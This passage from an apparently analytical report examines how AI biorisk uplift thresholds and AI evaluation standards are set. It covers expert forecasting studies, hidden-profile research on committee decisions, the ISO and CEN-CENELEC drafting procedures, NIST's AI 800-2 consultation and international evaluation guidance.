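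In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) instead made his own estimates of the risk that one person or a very small group causes an epidemic, then asked others to check them. In his main scenario, AI enables an additional 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers plan. He estimates that the annual probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0%, before any new safeguards.

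Six specialists and five superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, reviewed the model. They entered their estimates, saw a summary of everyone's answers and could then revise their own. Their medians were 0.1% and 0.6%, fairly close to Righetti's, but they had read his draft first, and he acknowledges that this may have anchored them. For some quantities, two reviewers' ranges did not overlap. After pooling, the 90% range for the higher figure still ran from 0.1% to 3.3%, wide enough that a committee could cite the survey as a reason either to act or to wait.

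### How well biosecurity experts predicted AI

The largest study of this kind, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), avoided anchoring people to an author's numbers. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again under 13 scenarios for AI ability and with various safeguards in place.

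| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with stronger safeguards on models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers. Participants also predicted when AI would reach each level of ability. Most expected it to take until after 2030 to match the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT, a test in the participants' own field. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey and more than five years earlier than they expected.

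A later study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues, found an error in the opposite direction. Active Site, a non-profit, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while the others also had language models from mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

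| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the groups were equal in size, the actual percentages would mean about five successes in the first and four in the second. A rough 95% interval for the uplift is −9 to +6 percentage points. A small benefit is therefore still possible, but a rise of 15 points, the gap between the two overall medians, looks very unlikely for those models.

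The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard the work is for beginners. But there were only 17 of them, and the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant. Committees that use superforecasters would still need virologists to choose the laboratory tasks and recognise when a novice has done them properly.

Parry and colleagues also used a method close to Cooke's. They scored everyone on 12 questions with known answers and looked separately at the best 15, of whom ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. This group's median estimate of the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole sample. That difference is much smaller than the disagreement among the forecasters. The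 middle half of estimates in the whole sample ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

When forecasters disagree this much, one person's answer can noticeably shift the plain average. If one of the 77 forecasters changed their answer from almost zero to 20%, the average would rise by 0.26 percentage points, nearly as much as the median estimate itself. The median would hardly move, but it also would not reflect anything that forecaster knew and the others did not.

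### Thresholds that depend on expert opinion

Suppose a committee wants developers to add safeguards once a model matches the best virologists on the VCT, because experts associate this with a fivefold rise in risk. The threshold depends on judgments about when models will reach that score, how much such a model would help a novice in a laboratory, and how much more likely an attack would then become. The experts expected models to reach the score much later than they did and overestimated how much mid-2025 models would help novices, and nobody can yet check their estimates of how much more likely an attack would become.

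Forecasts of dates are therefore a poor basis for a timetable. A committee that had planned in early 2025 to have its safeguards ready by 2030 would have been unprepared when models reached its threshold within months. A larger panel would not have solved the problem, because most participants were wrong in the same direction. A committee would do better to have developers test every new model and to agree in advance how to respond to the results.

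The trial's result suggests using a benchmark threshold mainly to decide when a laboratory trial is needed. But a trial like Active Site's takes eight weeks, plus time to recruit participants and analyse the results. The model may be in use throughout, so the committee has to decide whether temporary safeguards should apply. It also can't keep relying on an old trial. Active Site's participants used models from mid-2025, so their results are weak evidence about the much stronger models of December 2026.

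Experts can help more directly by saying, before a trial, what they would conclude from each possible result. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine repeating the trial with newer models. The median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of novices with language models succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. If a committee would accept a risk of up to 0.5%, a straight line between the first two points would put the threshold at a success rate of about 15%.

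The 15% figure is less reliable than it looks. A forecaster who already puts the risk at 1% would think the limit had been passed before the trial began, while one who puts it at 0.005% might not be worried even if half the novices succeeded. The committee should publish the individual curves with the median, so that readers can see how many experts would have set a different threshold.

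## What group discussion brings out and what it loses

A survey of experts covers only the questions somebody thought to ask, however carefully a facilitator pools the answers. Committees have a good reason to talk, because in a meeting a biologist can raise a problem that nobody else knew existed. But psychologists have found that groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

### The hidden-profile experiment

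In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked university students to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral and four bad. Candidates B and C each had four good points, eight neutral and four bad, so A was the best choice for anyone who saw all the information.

Each student read about the candidates alone, privately named a favourite and then joined a group of four to reach a decision. In some groups everyone had read the full profiles, while in others each student had read only part of them. In one version of the partial profiles, leaving out information made candidate B look best.

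| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Good points in the full profile | 8 | 4 |
| Good points each student saw | 2 | 4 |
| Bad points in the full profile | 4 | 4 |
| Bad points each student saw | 4 | 1 |

Each student saw a different two of A's eight good points, so the group as a whole knew all of them. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because members can identify the best option only if they pool facts that they hold alone. The researchers had even warned the students that others might have information they lacked.

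When all members had read everything, 83% of groups chose A, compared with only 18% of the 38 groups with scattered information. Discussion made matters worse in the version above, raising support for B from 61% of students to 75%. Another version split initial support between B and C in the hope that disagreement would prompt a more thorough search, but those groups did no better. All seven groups that found A despite the scattered information happened to start with at least two members who preferred it.

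Stasser and Titus give two reasons why group discussion tends to miss facts that only one member knows. People tend to bring up facts that support the option they already like, and a fact that many people know has more chances to come up. Suppose each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, independently of the others. In a committee of 12, a fact that everyone knows will come up 1 − 0.7¹² ≈ 99% of the time, but a fact that one person knows will come up only 30% of the time. If a second member knows it too, the chance rises to 51%, which is an argument for recruiting at least two people with each important speciality.

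*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024) reports its finding that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups with full information. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports two more of its results. The quality of a group's decision had a correlation of 0.56 with the share of the unshared facts that the group mentioned, but only 0.25 with the share of the discussion spent on such facts. Mentioning each unshared fact once therefore seems to matter more than discussing it at length.

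Later groups have often done better than the students in the 1985 study, though the tasks differ too much to reveal a trend. In Sharika and colleagues' experiment, 23 of 44 groups chose the right candidate for a university post. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid participants for good decisions and gave them all the same preferences, but most groups still chose an inferior option.

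### How a drafting meeting loses a fact

Suppose our uplift committee has 12 members and must choose a harmless laboratory task for its trial. Task A is to assemble a piece of DNA from a kit, and Task B is to keep a batch of cells alive for several weeks.

| Fact | Who knows it | Which task it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Task A costs half as much | All 12 members | A |
| Task A takes two weeks instead of eight | All 12 members | A |
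| Software can score Task A | All 12 members | A |
| With the newest kits, 95% of beginners complete Task A without help | One biologist | B |

The last fact outweighs the others because if 95% of novices succeed without the model, even a perfect model can raise their success rate by only 5 percentage points. If the threshold for concern were 15 points, every model would pass, however dangerous.

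The chair opens by asking which task people prefer, and nine members say Task A. The biologist, who teaches beginners but is new to the committee, says the latest kits are very good. A machine learning specialist takes this as another reason to choose Task A, because good kits should make results easier to reproduce. The discussion returns to costs. The minutes record that reliable kits are available, and the committee recommends using one in its next draft.

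The biologist spoke up, but nobody asked how often beginners succeed, and she assumed that the others could work out what she meant. The minutes were unlikely to include the success rate either, because groups' written summaries also favour information that was widely known beforehand, according to research by Stewart and Stasser cited in *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality*.

### Early preferences and status

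The chair's opening question probably contributed to the problem. Nicholson and colleagues describe experiments in which Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt gave some participants false information about what other group members preferred. Of these participants, 28% found the best option, compared with 61% of those who were told nothing about preferences. In face-to-face groups, 40% succeeded if they exchanged facts before preferences and 7% if they exchanged preferences first.

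Even when a group shares every fact, its members may still choose wrongly. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) gave people misleading partial information about job candidates, then the record of a discussion that contained every fact. Most still missed the right candidate. They had already formed a preference, and people judge new facts partly by whether they fit what they already think. If the biologist had stated the 95% figure clearly, members who had just spoken up for Task A might have questioned it more closely than they did the cost estimate.

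Status makes it harder for a newcomer to raise a fact that contradicts the group's view. Nicholson and colleagues cite a study finding that people rate a partner as more competent when the partner mentions facts that support their own view. The National Communication Association adds that members who don't show competence early in a discussion rarely change that impression later. A new member therefore has reason to wait before raising a contrary fact, and the group may settle on an answer in the meantime.

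Senior people can also help keep facts that only one member knows in the discussion. In *Diagnosing Groups* (1996), Larson and colleagues studied medical teams made up of a resident, an intern and a student, each of whom had seen a different version of an interview with a patient. The residents, who led the teams, repeated more information than the others, and repeated more and more of the unshared facts as the discussion went on. A committee chair could do the same on purpose by returning to any point that only one person has made.

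In the research that Nicholson and colleagues review, groups that had to rank all the options shared more information and made better decisions than groups that only had to pick one. Groups with a norm of criticism did better than groups with a norm of consensus, which should concern standards bodies that work by consensus. Assigning each member a candidate to defend brought out more unshared facts but did not improve decisions. Appointing a devil's advocate improved decisions but caused more personal friction. Nicholson and colleagues tested a gentler exercise, in which members imagine that their decision has already failed and explain why. It improved both information sharing and decisions. In our example, a member asked to explain why the trial had missed a dangerous model might well have answered that a task was too easy.

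A language model can also facilitate a group's discussion. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, ran a hidden-profile hiring task with 138 groups of three people in an online chat. In two-thirds of the groups, a model that did not know the candidates' attributes summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members and argued for alternatives when agreement came too quickly. Groups with the model chose the right candidate 56.5% of the time, compared with 32.6% for groups without it.

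The model worked equally well whether it wrote to the whole group or privately to each member. But groups clearly disclosed more only when it wrote to the whole group. Those groups mentioned on average 2.3 of the six unshared facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without a model. Groups with a model were also much more likely to be unanimous, which may explain part of the benefit, because a group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right person. The comparison groups had no facilitator, so a committee with a good chair might gain less.

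### Knowing who knows what

A chair can ask the biologist about beginners only if the chair knows she has taught them. Psychologists use the term transactive memory for a group's shared knowledge of who knows what. It lets each member remember less, because they can ask the right colleague.

Stasser et al. (1995), in *Expert Roles and Information Exchange during Discussion*, studied group discussion using a murder mystery. Each group of three had all the clues between them, and each member had extra clues about a particular suspect. When the researchers told the whole group who knew more about whom, the groups mentioned more of the clues that only one member had and identified the murderer more often. Privately telling each member that they would receive extra information about one suspect had no such benefit, which suggests that the other members need to know whom to ask.

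It is less clear how many other members need to know who the expert is. Social Science Space (2013) describes an experiment in which one group member had more information about a fictional company than the rest. Groups discussed unshared information much more thoroughly if a majority knew who the expert was than if half or fewer did. By contrast, *The Catalyst Effect* reports that when knowledge is scattered in a way that makes coordination hard, a group can do better if one central member knows who knows what than if every member knows only a little about who knows what. A committee can use both findings by giving all its members a directory of expertise and choosing a chair who knows it well.

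The directory has to list specific experience, such as "taught 200 beginners to use DNA kits since 2024", because "biologist" alone would not have helped our chair. Formal committees do not always make this easy. JTC 21's online platform, for example, does not even name its experts' employers.

Mixed committees have the most trouble building transactive memory, a shared understanding of who knows what, although they also have the most to gain from it. *Transactive memory systems in context* (Bachrach, Lewis and colleagues, 2019) combined 76 studies and found that teams whose members had more varied knowledge tended to have weaker transactive memory. *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch) analysed 72 studies covering 4,795 groups and found that people share less information when their knowledge differs more, and share more when discussions are structured. *Conditioning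 team cognition* (2023) found that knowing who knows what is more closely tied to performance in teams spread across places and times, as most international standards groups are.

Announcing roles may lead members to stop questioning the expert on beginners. Somebody should still ask where she got her figure of 95%, because it might come from talented students at one university. This risk could not arise in the murder mystery, since all its clues were true.

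### Words that mean different things in different fields

The machine learning specialist heard the biologist's remark about good kits and drew the opposite conclusion from the one she intended. Specialists can misunderstand each other in the same way over the main terms of a standard.

| Word | One common meaning | Another common meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | For safety engineers, the probability of harm combined with its severity | In ISO's general standard on risk management, the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be good or bad |
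| Validity | For psychologists, how well the evidence supports a particular use of a test score | For machine learning researchers, "validation" often means checking a model on data held back from training |
| Red teaming | For security testers, imitating a real attacker against a whole organisation, often without warning its defenders | For AI developers, trying prompts that might draw harmful output from a model |
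| Capability | For AI evaluators, what a model can do | For intelligence analysts, the skills, money and equipment that an attacker has |

Suppose a draft says "red teaming found no high-risk capability". A developer might take this to mean that a week of prompting produced no dangerous answers. A security analyst might think testers had simulated a complete attack and failed. Both could approve the sentence without noticing that they read it differently until a tester asked what to do.

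A glossary helps, but specialists can also cooperate without agreeing on every meaning. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989), by Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer, describes how this worked at a zoology museum in Berkeley. The director wanted evidence for his theories about evolution and the environment, amateur naturalists wanted to preserve a record of California's wildlife, and trappers wanted to earn money. The director asked all of them to use a standard method to record where and when they found each animal, which they could do without caring about his theories. Star and Griesemer call things like these records and specimens boundary objects. Each group can use them for its own purposes, but they stay stable enough for everyone to recognise them.

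In *Image and Logic* (1997), the historian Peter Galison compares theorists, experimenters and instrument builders in physics to traders from different cultures, who can agree on an exchange without agreeing on what the goods mean. The three groups often understand the same object differently, but in such a "trading zone" people develop a simplified common language, which may grow richer if they work together for long enough. A committee that meets for years could develop one too, but its members might then forget that outside readers of the standard don't know it.

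A one-page threat model could serve as a boundary object for the uplift committee. The biologists could use it to choose a laboratory task, the statisticians to decide whom to recruit, and the lawyers to identify details that must stay secret. But if the page describes the attacker only as "a novice", the biologists may imagine a first-year student while the security analysts imagine an engineer with no laboratory experience. The committee should therefore add examples of people who would and would not count as novices.

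A sample test item can reveal more. The chair could circulate a full description of Task A and ask each member to write down what would count as success and what percentage of novices they expect to succeed without a model. The biologist would write 95%. If most of the others wrote about 25%, the chair would have an obvious reason to ask her why, and her answer would include the fact that was lost in the earlier meeting.

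The ideas of Star and Griesemer and of Galison come from historical case studies, and we can't judge from these how much a committee would gain by using the ideas deliberately. A boundary object also works partly because people can leave some of its meaning open, but two laboratories applying the same standard need to run the same test. The committee therefore eventually has to settle any difference that would change what a tester does.

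### Committees that meet for years

Most hidden-profile experiments use students or online volunteers, who briefly discuss an invented case. Every fact they receive is true, and the task has a best answer. Members of a standards committee can check facts between meetings and reopen a bad decision. But they have employers and reputations to protect, so some may keep quiet on purpose. A fact that only one member knows may also be wrong.

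Experience of working together should help. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups of three another mystery to solve. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues. When the clues were scattered, groups of three acquaintances and groups of two acquaintances and a stranger did best. A committee with a stable core might therefore be better at finding hidden facts than the laboratory results suggest, and it could add new members without losing that advantage.

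The basic problem also affects professionals. *Zoom and its Discontents*, which discusses group decisions in children's heart medicine, cites a study in which clinical teams made significantly more wrong diagnoses when the case contained a hidden profile. It also cites Lu and colleagues, who found online groups as good as face-to-face ones at making decisions and at sharing facts that not all members knew. That is encouraging for committees that work mostly by teleconference, although another review it cites found that virtual teams have trouble using the information they share. *Empirical perspectives of transactive memory systems* (Zhou and Pazos, 2020) found no significant difference between laboratory and field studies of transactive memory.

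For *How Professors Think* (2009), the sociologist Michèle Lamont interviewed members of 12 American panels that awarded research funding in the social sciences and humanities. Panel members usually deferred to whoever knew the applicant's field best and tried to judge each proposal by that field's standards. This protects specialist knowledge from uninformed criticism, but it works less well for a question that belongs to several fields, such as the threshold for concern in an uplift trial, because each specialist may wait for another to take the lead.

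Agreement within a panel can also be misleading. For *'Your comments are meaner than your score'* (2017), Elizabeth Pier and colleagues recruited experienced reviewers from the US National Institutes of Health and had four panels score the same grant applications. Discussion brought the scores within each panel closer together but moved the panels further apart. The two groups in the malware pilot diverged similarly. For important decisions such as the threshold for concern, an uplift committee could split into two mixed groups that discuss the same evidence separately. If one group proposed 5 points and the other 20, the members would know that the agreement within each group depended heavily on who was in it.

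## How drafts become agreed text

The two halves of the uplift committee might propose thresholds of 5 and 20 percentage points, but the standard needs one answer. The committee could settle on a number, write something vaguer such as "a meaningful rise", or leave the choice to whoever uses the standard. The result depends partly on the procedure for turning drafts into agreed text, which determines who can still object and how.

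### The path of a formal standard

ISO defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The committee must also try to consider everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments. Under ISO's rules, people who maintain their opposition have a right to be heard but no veto, and the committee's leaders decide case by case whether the objectors are an important part of the concerned interests. If only one biologist objects that the laboratory task is too easy, the leaders can record her objection and proceed.

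An ISO standard normally goes through six stages.

| Stage | What happens | Usual time for votes or comments | What a specialist can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National bodies vote on whether to start, and in a large committee at least five must offer experts | 12 weeks | What the standard will cover |
| Working draft | These experts write the text | No fixed period | Almost anything |
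| Committee draft | National bodies comment and the experts revise | 8 to 16 weeks | Definitions and methods, with a good argument |
| Enquiry draft | All of ISO's national members can vote and comment | 12 weeks | Details, or larger faults if enough countries vote no |
| Final draft | National members vote yes or no | 8 weeks | Hardly anything |
| Publication | ISO edits and publishes the text | A few weeks | Nothing until the next revision |

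The enquiry draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by the committee's participating countries are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A vote against counts only if it comes with technical reasons. If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, ISO can skip the final vote.

ISO schedules its projects to take 18, 24 or 36 months. ISO/IEC/ITU (2026) list a new project on the governance of information technology with a 36-month schedule. In February 2026, ETUC reported that SC 42 had approved ISO/IEC 26200, a project on evaluating large language models. If this project also takes 36 months, the standard will come out in early 2029, when today's models will be long out of date.

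Specialists have the most influence while the working draft is being written, but only if a national body or a liaison organization has sent them. After that, they contribute mostly through comments, which national bodies submit in a table with columns for the clause, the type of comment, the reason and the proposed change. A biologist could write that 95% of beginners complete the task in clause 6.2 without help, and propose a task that fewer than 40% complete. A colleague who can tell that the protocol will fail, but cannot explain why, could not fill in the proposed change.

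The biologist must first persuade her national committee to forward the comment. The project's editor then proposes an answer, and if the editor rejects it, someone has to argue for the comment at a meeting. The trade unions complained in their slides for the CEN and CENELEC seminar that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part.

In Europe, a committee that changes a draft significantly after the public enquiry should hold another one, according to KAN's *European working group incorporates the comments*, an explainer from the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work. A late comment that requires a different laboratory task could therefore delay the standard by months, while one that corrects a formula would cause almost no delay. This gives the committee a reason to save the biologist's comment for the next edition, even if it agrees with her.

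### JTC 21's delays and a failed vote

JTC 21 had to follow a similar path while the AI Act's deadlines approached. Euronews (2025) reported in April that the committee's standards, due that August, would not be ready until 2026. In a presentation to the Council of the EU, CEN and CENELEC said building consensus takes time and many of the experts were new to drafting standards. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter about AI standards, adds that the Act contains requirements that existing international projects did not cover. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 had also delayed the work by more than a year.

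In autumn 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to speed up the work. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes three of them:

- On 30 September, the boards postponed new AI projects that the Commission had not requested.
- In mid-October, they asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish the most delayed drafts.
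- They also allowed JTC 21's standards to go straight to publication after a successful public enquiry, without a final vote.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the small group would finish six drafts, with the aim of making the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The working groups would still see each draft before the public enquiry. But if a draft passed its enquiry and skipped the final vote, JTC 21 would deal with the comments only in the next version. Several key participants opposed the departure from the usual process, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025).

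The first standard to face an enquiry under these rules, prEN 18286 on quality management for companies that provide AI systems, failed. ETUC reports that too few national members had voted for it when the enquiry closed in January 2026, and that the members in favour did not represent the required share of the population. The enquiry produced 1,288 comments. The editor proposed an answer to each, and JTC 21 set aside five days in London in March for people who wanted an answer reconsidered. Five eight-hour days allow less than two minutes per comment, so most of the editor's answers must have stood without discussion.

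The revised draft then went to a final vote, which closed on 11 June, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July (Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it as the first standard published in support of the EU AI Act.

The shortcut therefore saved no time on this standard and may have contributed to the failed vote. Under the normal rules, a country that broadly liked the draft could vote yes and expect JTC 21 to consider its comments before the final vote. A yes vote under the exceptional rules made it more likely that those comments would have to wait for the next edition, so a country that wanted a mistake fixed had a stronger reason to vote no. There is no public evidence of how many countries reasoned this way.

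The small drafting group may have helped more. ETUC wrote in February that work had accelerated significantly since December, and the draft on risk management had already gone to the Commission for review. Yet a fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists EN 18286 as published but the standards on risk management and trustworthiness as still under development. The target of late 2026 looks doubtful for much of the set.

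The EU has meanwhile postponed the rules that the standards support. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and law enforcement will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The delay helps companies that were waiting for standards, but people affected by these systems will wait longer for the law's protection.

CEN and CENELEC plan a more careful version of the shortcut for 2027. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process*, a standard can then go straight to publication after a positive enquiry if the committee has considered every comment and agreed on no technical changes. This would save time on drafts with nothing important left to fix, without giving countries the same reason to vote no.

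### What consensus costs and what it achieves

*Standard Setting Committees* (2012), by the economist Timothy Simcoe, is the best-known study of delay in standards committees. It examines why the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) took longer to produce standards between 1993 and 2003, as the internet changed from a research network into a business. IETF working groups write many of the technical rules that computers use to communicate, and their chairs look for "rough consensus" instead of counting votes.

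Simcoe estimated the commercial stakes in each working group from the share of its email that came from company addresses. He then compared proposed standards with documents that the same organisation published only for information, which companies had less reason to fight over. As commercial participation grew, the standards slowed down more than the informational documents did. A heavier workload would probably have delayed both, so the comparison supports Simcoe's explanation that conflicts of interest caused much of the slowdown. It does less to rule out that companies were drawn to standards that were becoming harder to write.

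Higher stakes cause longer delays. Suppose two developers each want the uplift standard to prescribe their own method of capability elicitation, and each loses $100,000 for every month without a standard. Holding out can be worthwhile for up to ten months if winning is worth $1 million, and for up to 50 months if it is worth $5 million. Either company can hold out without saying anything false, by continuing to find technical objections to the other's method.

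Holding out can also help a committee select a good proposal. In *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (2012), Joseph Farrell and Simcoe analysed a mathematical model in which a company knows the quality of its own proposal but the others do not. Companies with better proposals are willing to hold out longer. Sometimes the improvement isn't worth the wait, and choosing at random is better. Farrell and Simcoe also found that letting a neutral outsider break deadlocks can work better than either method, even if the outsider knows nothing about the proposals. An uplift committee could give its chair this role after, say, six months of deadlock.

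Consensus also gives people who notice a mistake time and power to get it fixed. JTC 21, for example, challenged the definition of risk in ISO/IEC 42001. Because the vote on EN 18286 failed, JTC 21 had to answer the comments before publication instead of after. But we do not know how many of the 1,288 comments pointed out real errors. Some were probably about wording, and others may have repeated each other.

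The other main argument for consensus is that people are more likely to use a standard they helped write. In Europe, adoption is partly obligatory, because CEN and CENELEC members must adopt a finished European standard unchanged as a national standard. For voluntary standards, there is little evidence. Lane (2024), in *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards*, reports that most standards bodies do not track what happens to their standards after finishing them. Lane also warns that companies that help develop standards may differ from those that do not. A company that spends two years on a testing standard may already have a good testing team, so its later success would be weak evidence that the standard or consensus was beneficial.

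A committee under pressure to agree may also make the text vaguer. Both halves of the uplift committee could accept "a meaningful rise" while one half continues to use 5 points in practice and the other 20. They would have voted for the same text, but their disagreement would return as soon as two laboratories tested the same model.

### NIST AI 800-2 and a comment from Princeton

A government agency can publish guidance without any of these votes. NIST released its draft AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models, on 30 January 2026 and took comments by email until 31 March. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked what was missing, wrong or unclear, which practices were already established, and when other kinds of test would be more useful. Commenters could send anything from a bulleted list to a marked-up copy of the draft, without going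 through a national body.

One response came from researchers who had studied the reliability of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks on their own. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) drew on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers had borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power, the car industry and industrial control, where engineers have long known that average performance is a poor guide to safety. They measured four things:

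- Consistency: whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.
- Robustness: whether it copes with changes such as a reworded instruction or a software fault.
- Predictability: whether it can tell when it is likely to fail.
- Safety: how much harm its failures cause.

Models released between early 2024 and late 2025 became steadily more accurate, but their overall reliability improved only slightly. An ordinary accuracy score can hide poor reliability. Suppose two agents each complete 70 out of 100 tasks. The first always completes the same 70, while the second has a 70% chance of completing any given task. If both attempt every task five times, the first will succeed all five times on 70 tasks, but the second on only about 17, because 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17. A user can keep the first agent away from the 30 tasks it cannot do, but the second may fail at any task.

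The researchers tied their requests to numbered practices in the draft, so NIST could see where each change would go. The draft presented the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and certainty, but the researchers wanted evaluators to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement. They also asked for a warning about mistakes in benchmark answer keys. An agent that is confident and correct will look overconfident if the key marks its answer wrong. When the researchers used only tasks without known grading errors, predictability scores rose for almost every agent.

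NIST could add the warning about answer keys in one sentence. Making reliability a main objective would be a bigger change, because the draft focuses on capabilities and running every task five times would cost roughly five times as much. The warning therefore probably has a better chance of being adopted, even though reliability is closer to the researchers' main point. An open consultation brings in new knowledge after the agency has already chosen the document's scope.

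NIST did not plan to publish the comments, so outsiders will have trouble checking what it does with them. Some commenters have posted their own, including a group of civil rights and civil society organisations (National Fair Housing Alliance, *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, 2026). But a reader who finds a change in the final text will not be able to tell how many people asked for it, or who asked for the opposite.

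### What the International Network agreed on

The International Network of government institutes started with general principles. Its members met researchers and companies in San Diego in December 2025, and in February 2026 the network published eight areas of consensus and five open questions. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the areas of consensus. Evaluators should:

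- decide what a test is for before running it;
- describe their methods openly enough for others to repeat the test;
- aim for a model's best performance or its everyday performance, depending on the purpose;
- check the quality of both the design and the results;
- report each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings understandable to non-specialists;
- make results more valid, for example by estimating uncertainty and using realistic conditions;
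- consider different languages and cultures.

No government seems likely to oppose any of these. The open questions are closer to the decisions that an uplift committee has to make. Members had not settled whether evaluations should use risk models, which explain how the thing being tested could lead to harm, or how much information evaluators should share. They had also left open what to prioritise when money is short, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system instead of just the model inside it.

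NIST's work influenced the list. Its *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the consensus as preliminary and says it reflects many of the American centre's efforts, including the draft of AI 800-2. The centre had a reason to emphasise this, since it also promised to advocate for US interests in the network. But a member that arrives with a detailed draft has an advantage, as does a company that brings its internal policy to a standards committee.

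The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance, *Best Practice*, when members met in Seoul in July 2026. The guidance is for third-party evaluators and covers existing automated tests. It is more specific than the February list. For example, it suggests using 70–80% of a benchmark's questions to tune prompts and settings and keeping the other 20–30% for the final result, so that testers don't report a score on the same questions they used for tuning.

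The split works badly for small benchmarks. If a benchmark has 100 questions and the testers keep 25 for the final result, a score of 80% is consistent with a true accuracy from about 64% to 96%. With all 100 questions, the range would be 72% to 88%. The guidance calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the number of questions usually matters more, but evaluators in a hurry may remember only the percentages.

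The guidance does not cover how to build new tests or interpret results. It also leaves out six kinds of evaluation.

| Left out | What it involves | Specific reason in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming and other safeguard tests | Attacking a model to find weaknesses | None |
| Agent tests | Testing models that use tools and work through long tasks | They raise extra problems that other documents cover in more depth |
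| Expert capability assessments | Using specialist knowledge to judge whether a model works at a professional level | None |
| Propensity tests | Measuring how likely a model is to behave in a certain way | None |
| Human uplift studies | Comparing what people can do with and without a model | None, but it refers readers to suggestions from RAND |
| Open-world evaluations | Testing models on open-ended tasks in real settings | The field is still emerging, and a separate paper has more detail |

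The network says it also chose automated tests because they can handle large numbers of results and treat different models alike, and because new evaluators will probably run them first. It may cover the other kinds later, and its members plan to pay particular attention to agents next.

These reasons are plausible but probably incomplete. Several of the missing evaluations depend on knowledge from outside machine learning, and some of the evidence behind them is secret, so ten governments would find it harder to agree on them. For automated tests, the network could also build on NIST's existing draft. But a shortage of time could have produced the same list. The guidance warns that automating scoring can push evaluators towards what a machine can easily score. Committees may be similarly drawn to subjects on which they can easily agree.

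The guidance cites the Princeton research only as further reading on agents, one of the subjects it excludes. It recommends several trials per question but tells evaluators to balance the number of trials against the budget, which is close to the approach the Princeton researchers had criticised. In July the guidance still linked to NIST's January draft, so it does not show how NIST responded to their comment.

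UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists papers by individual institutes on three of the five open questions: Singapore's on testing whole systems, Canada's on sharing information and France's on setting priorities. Publishing separately lets an institute give detailed advice without waiting for nine others to approve every sentence, but the advice has only that institute's authority. The list includes no paper on risk models, the question that matters most for testing biological uplift.

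### The zero draft on testing

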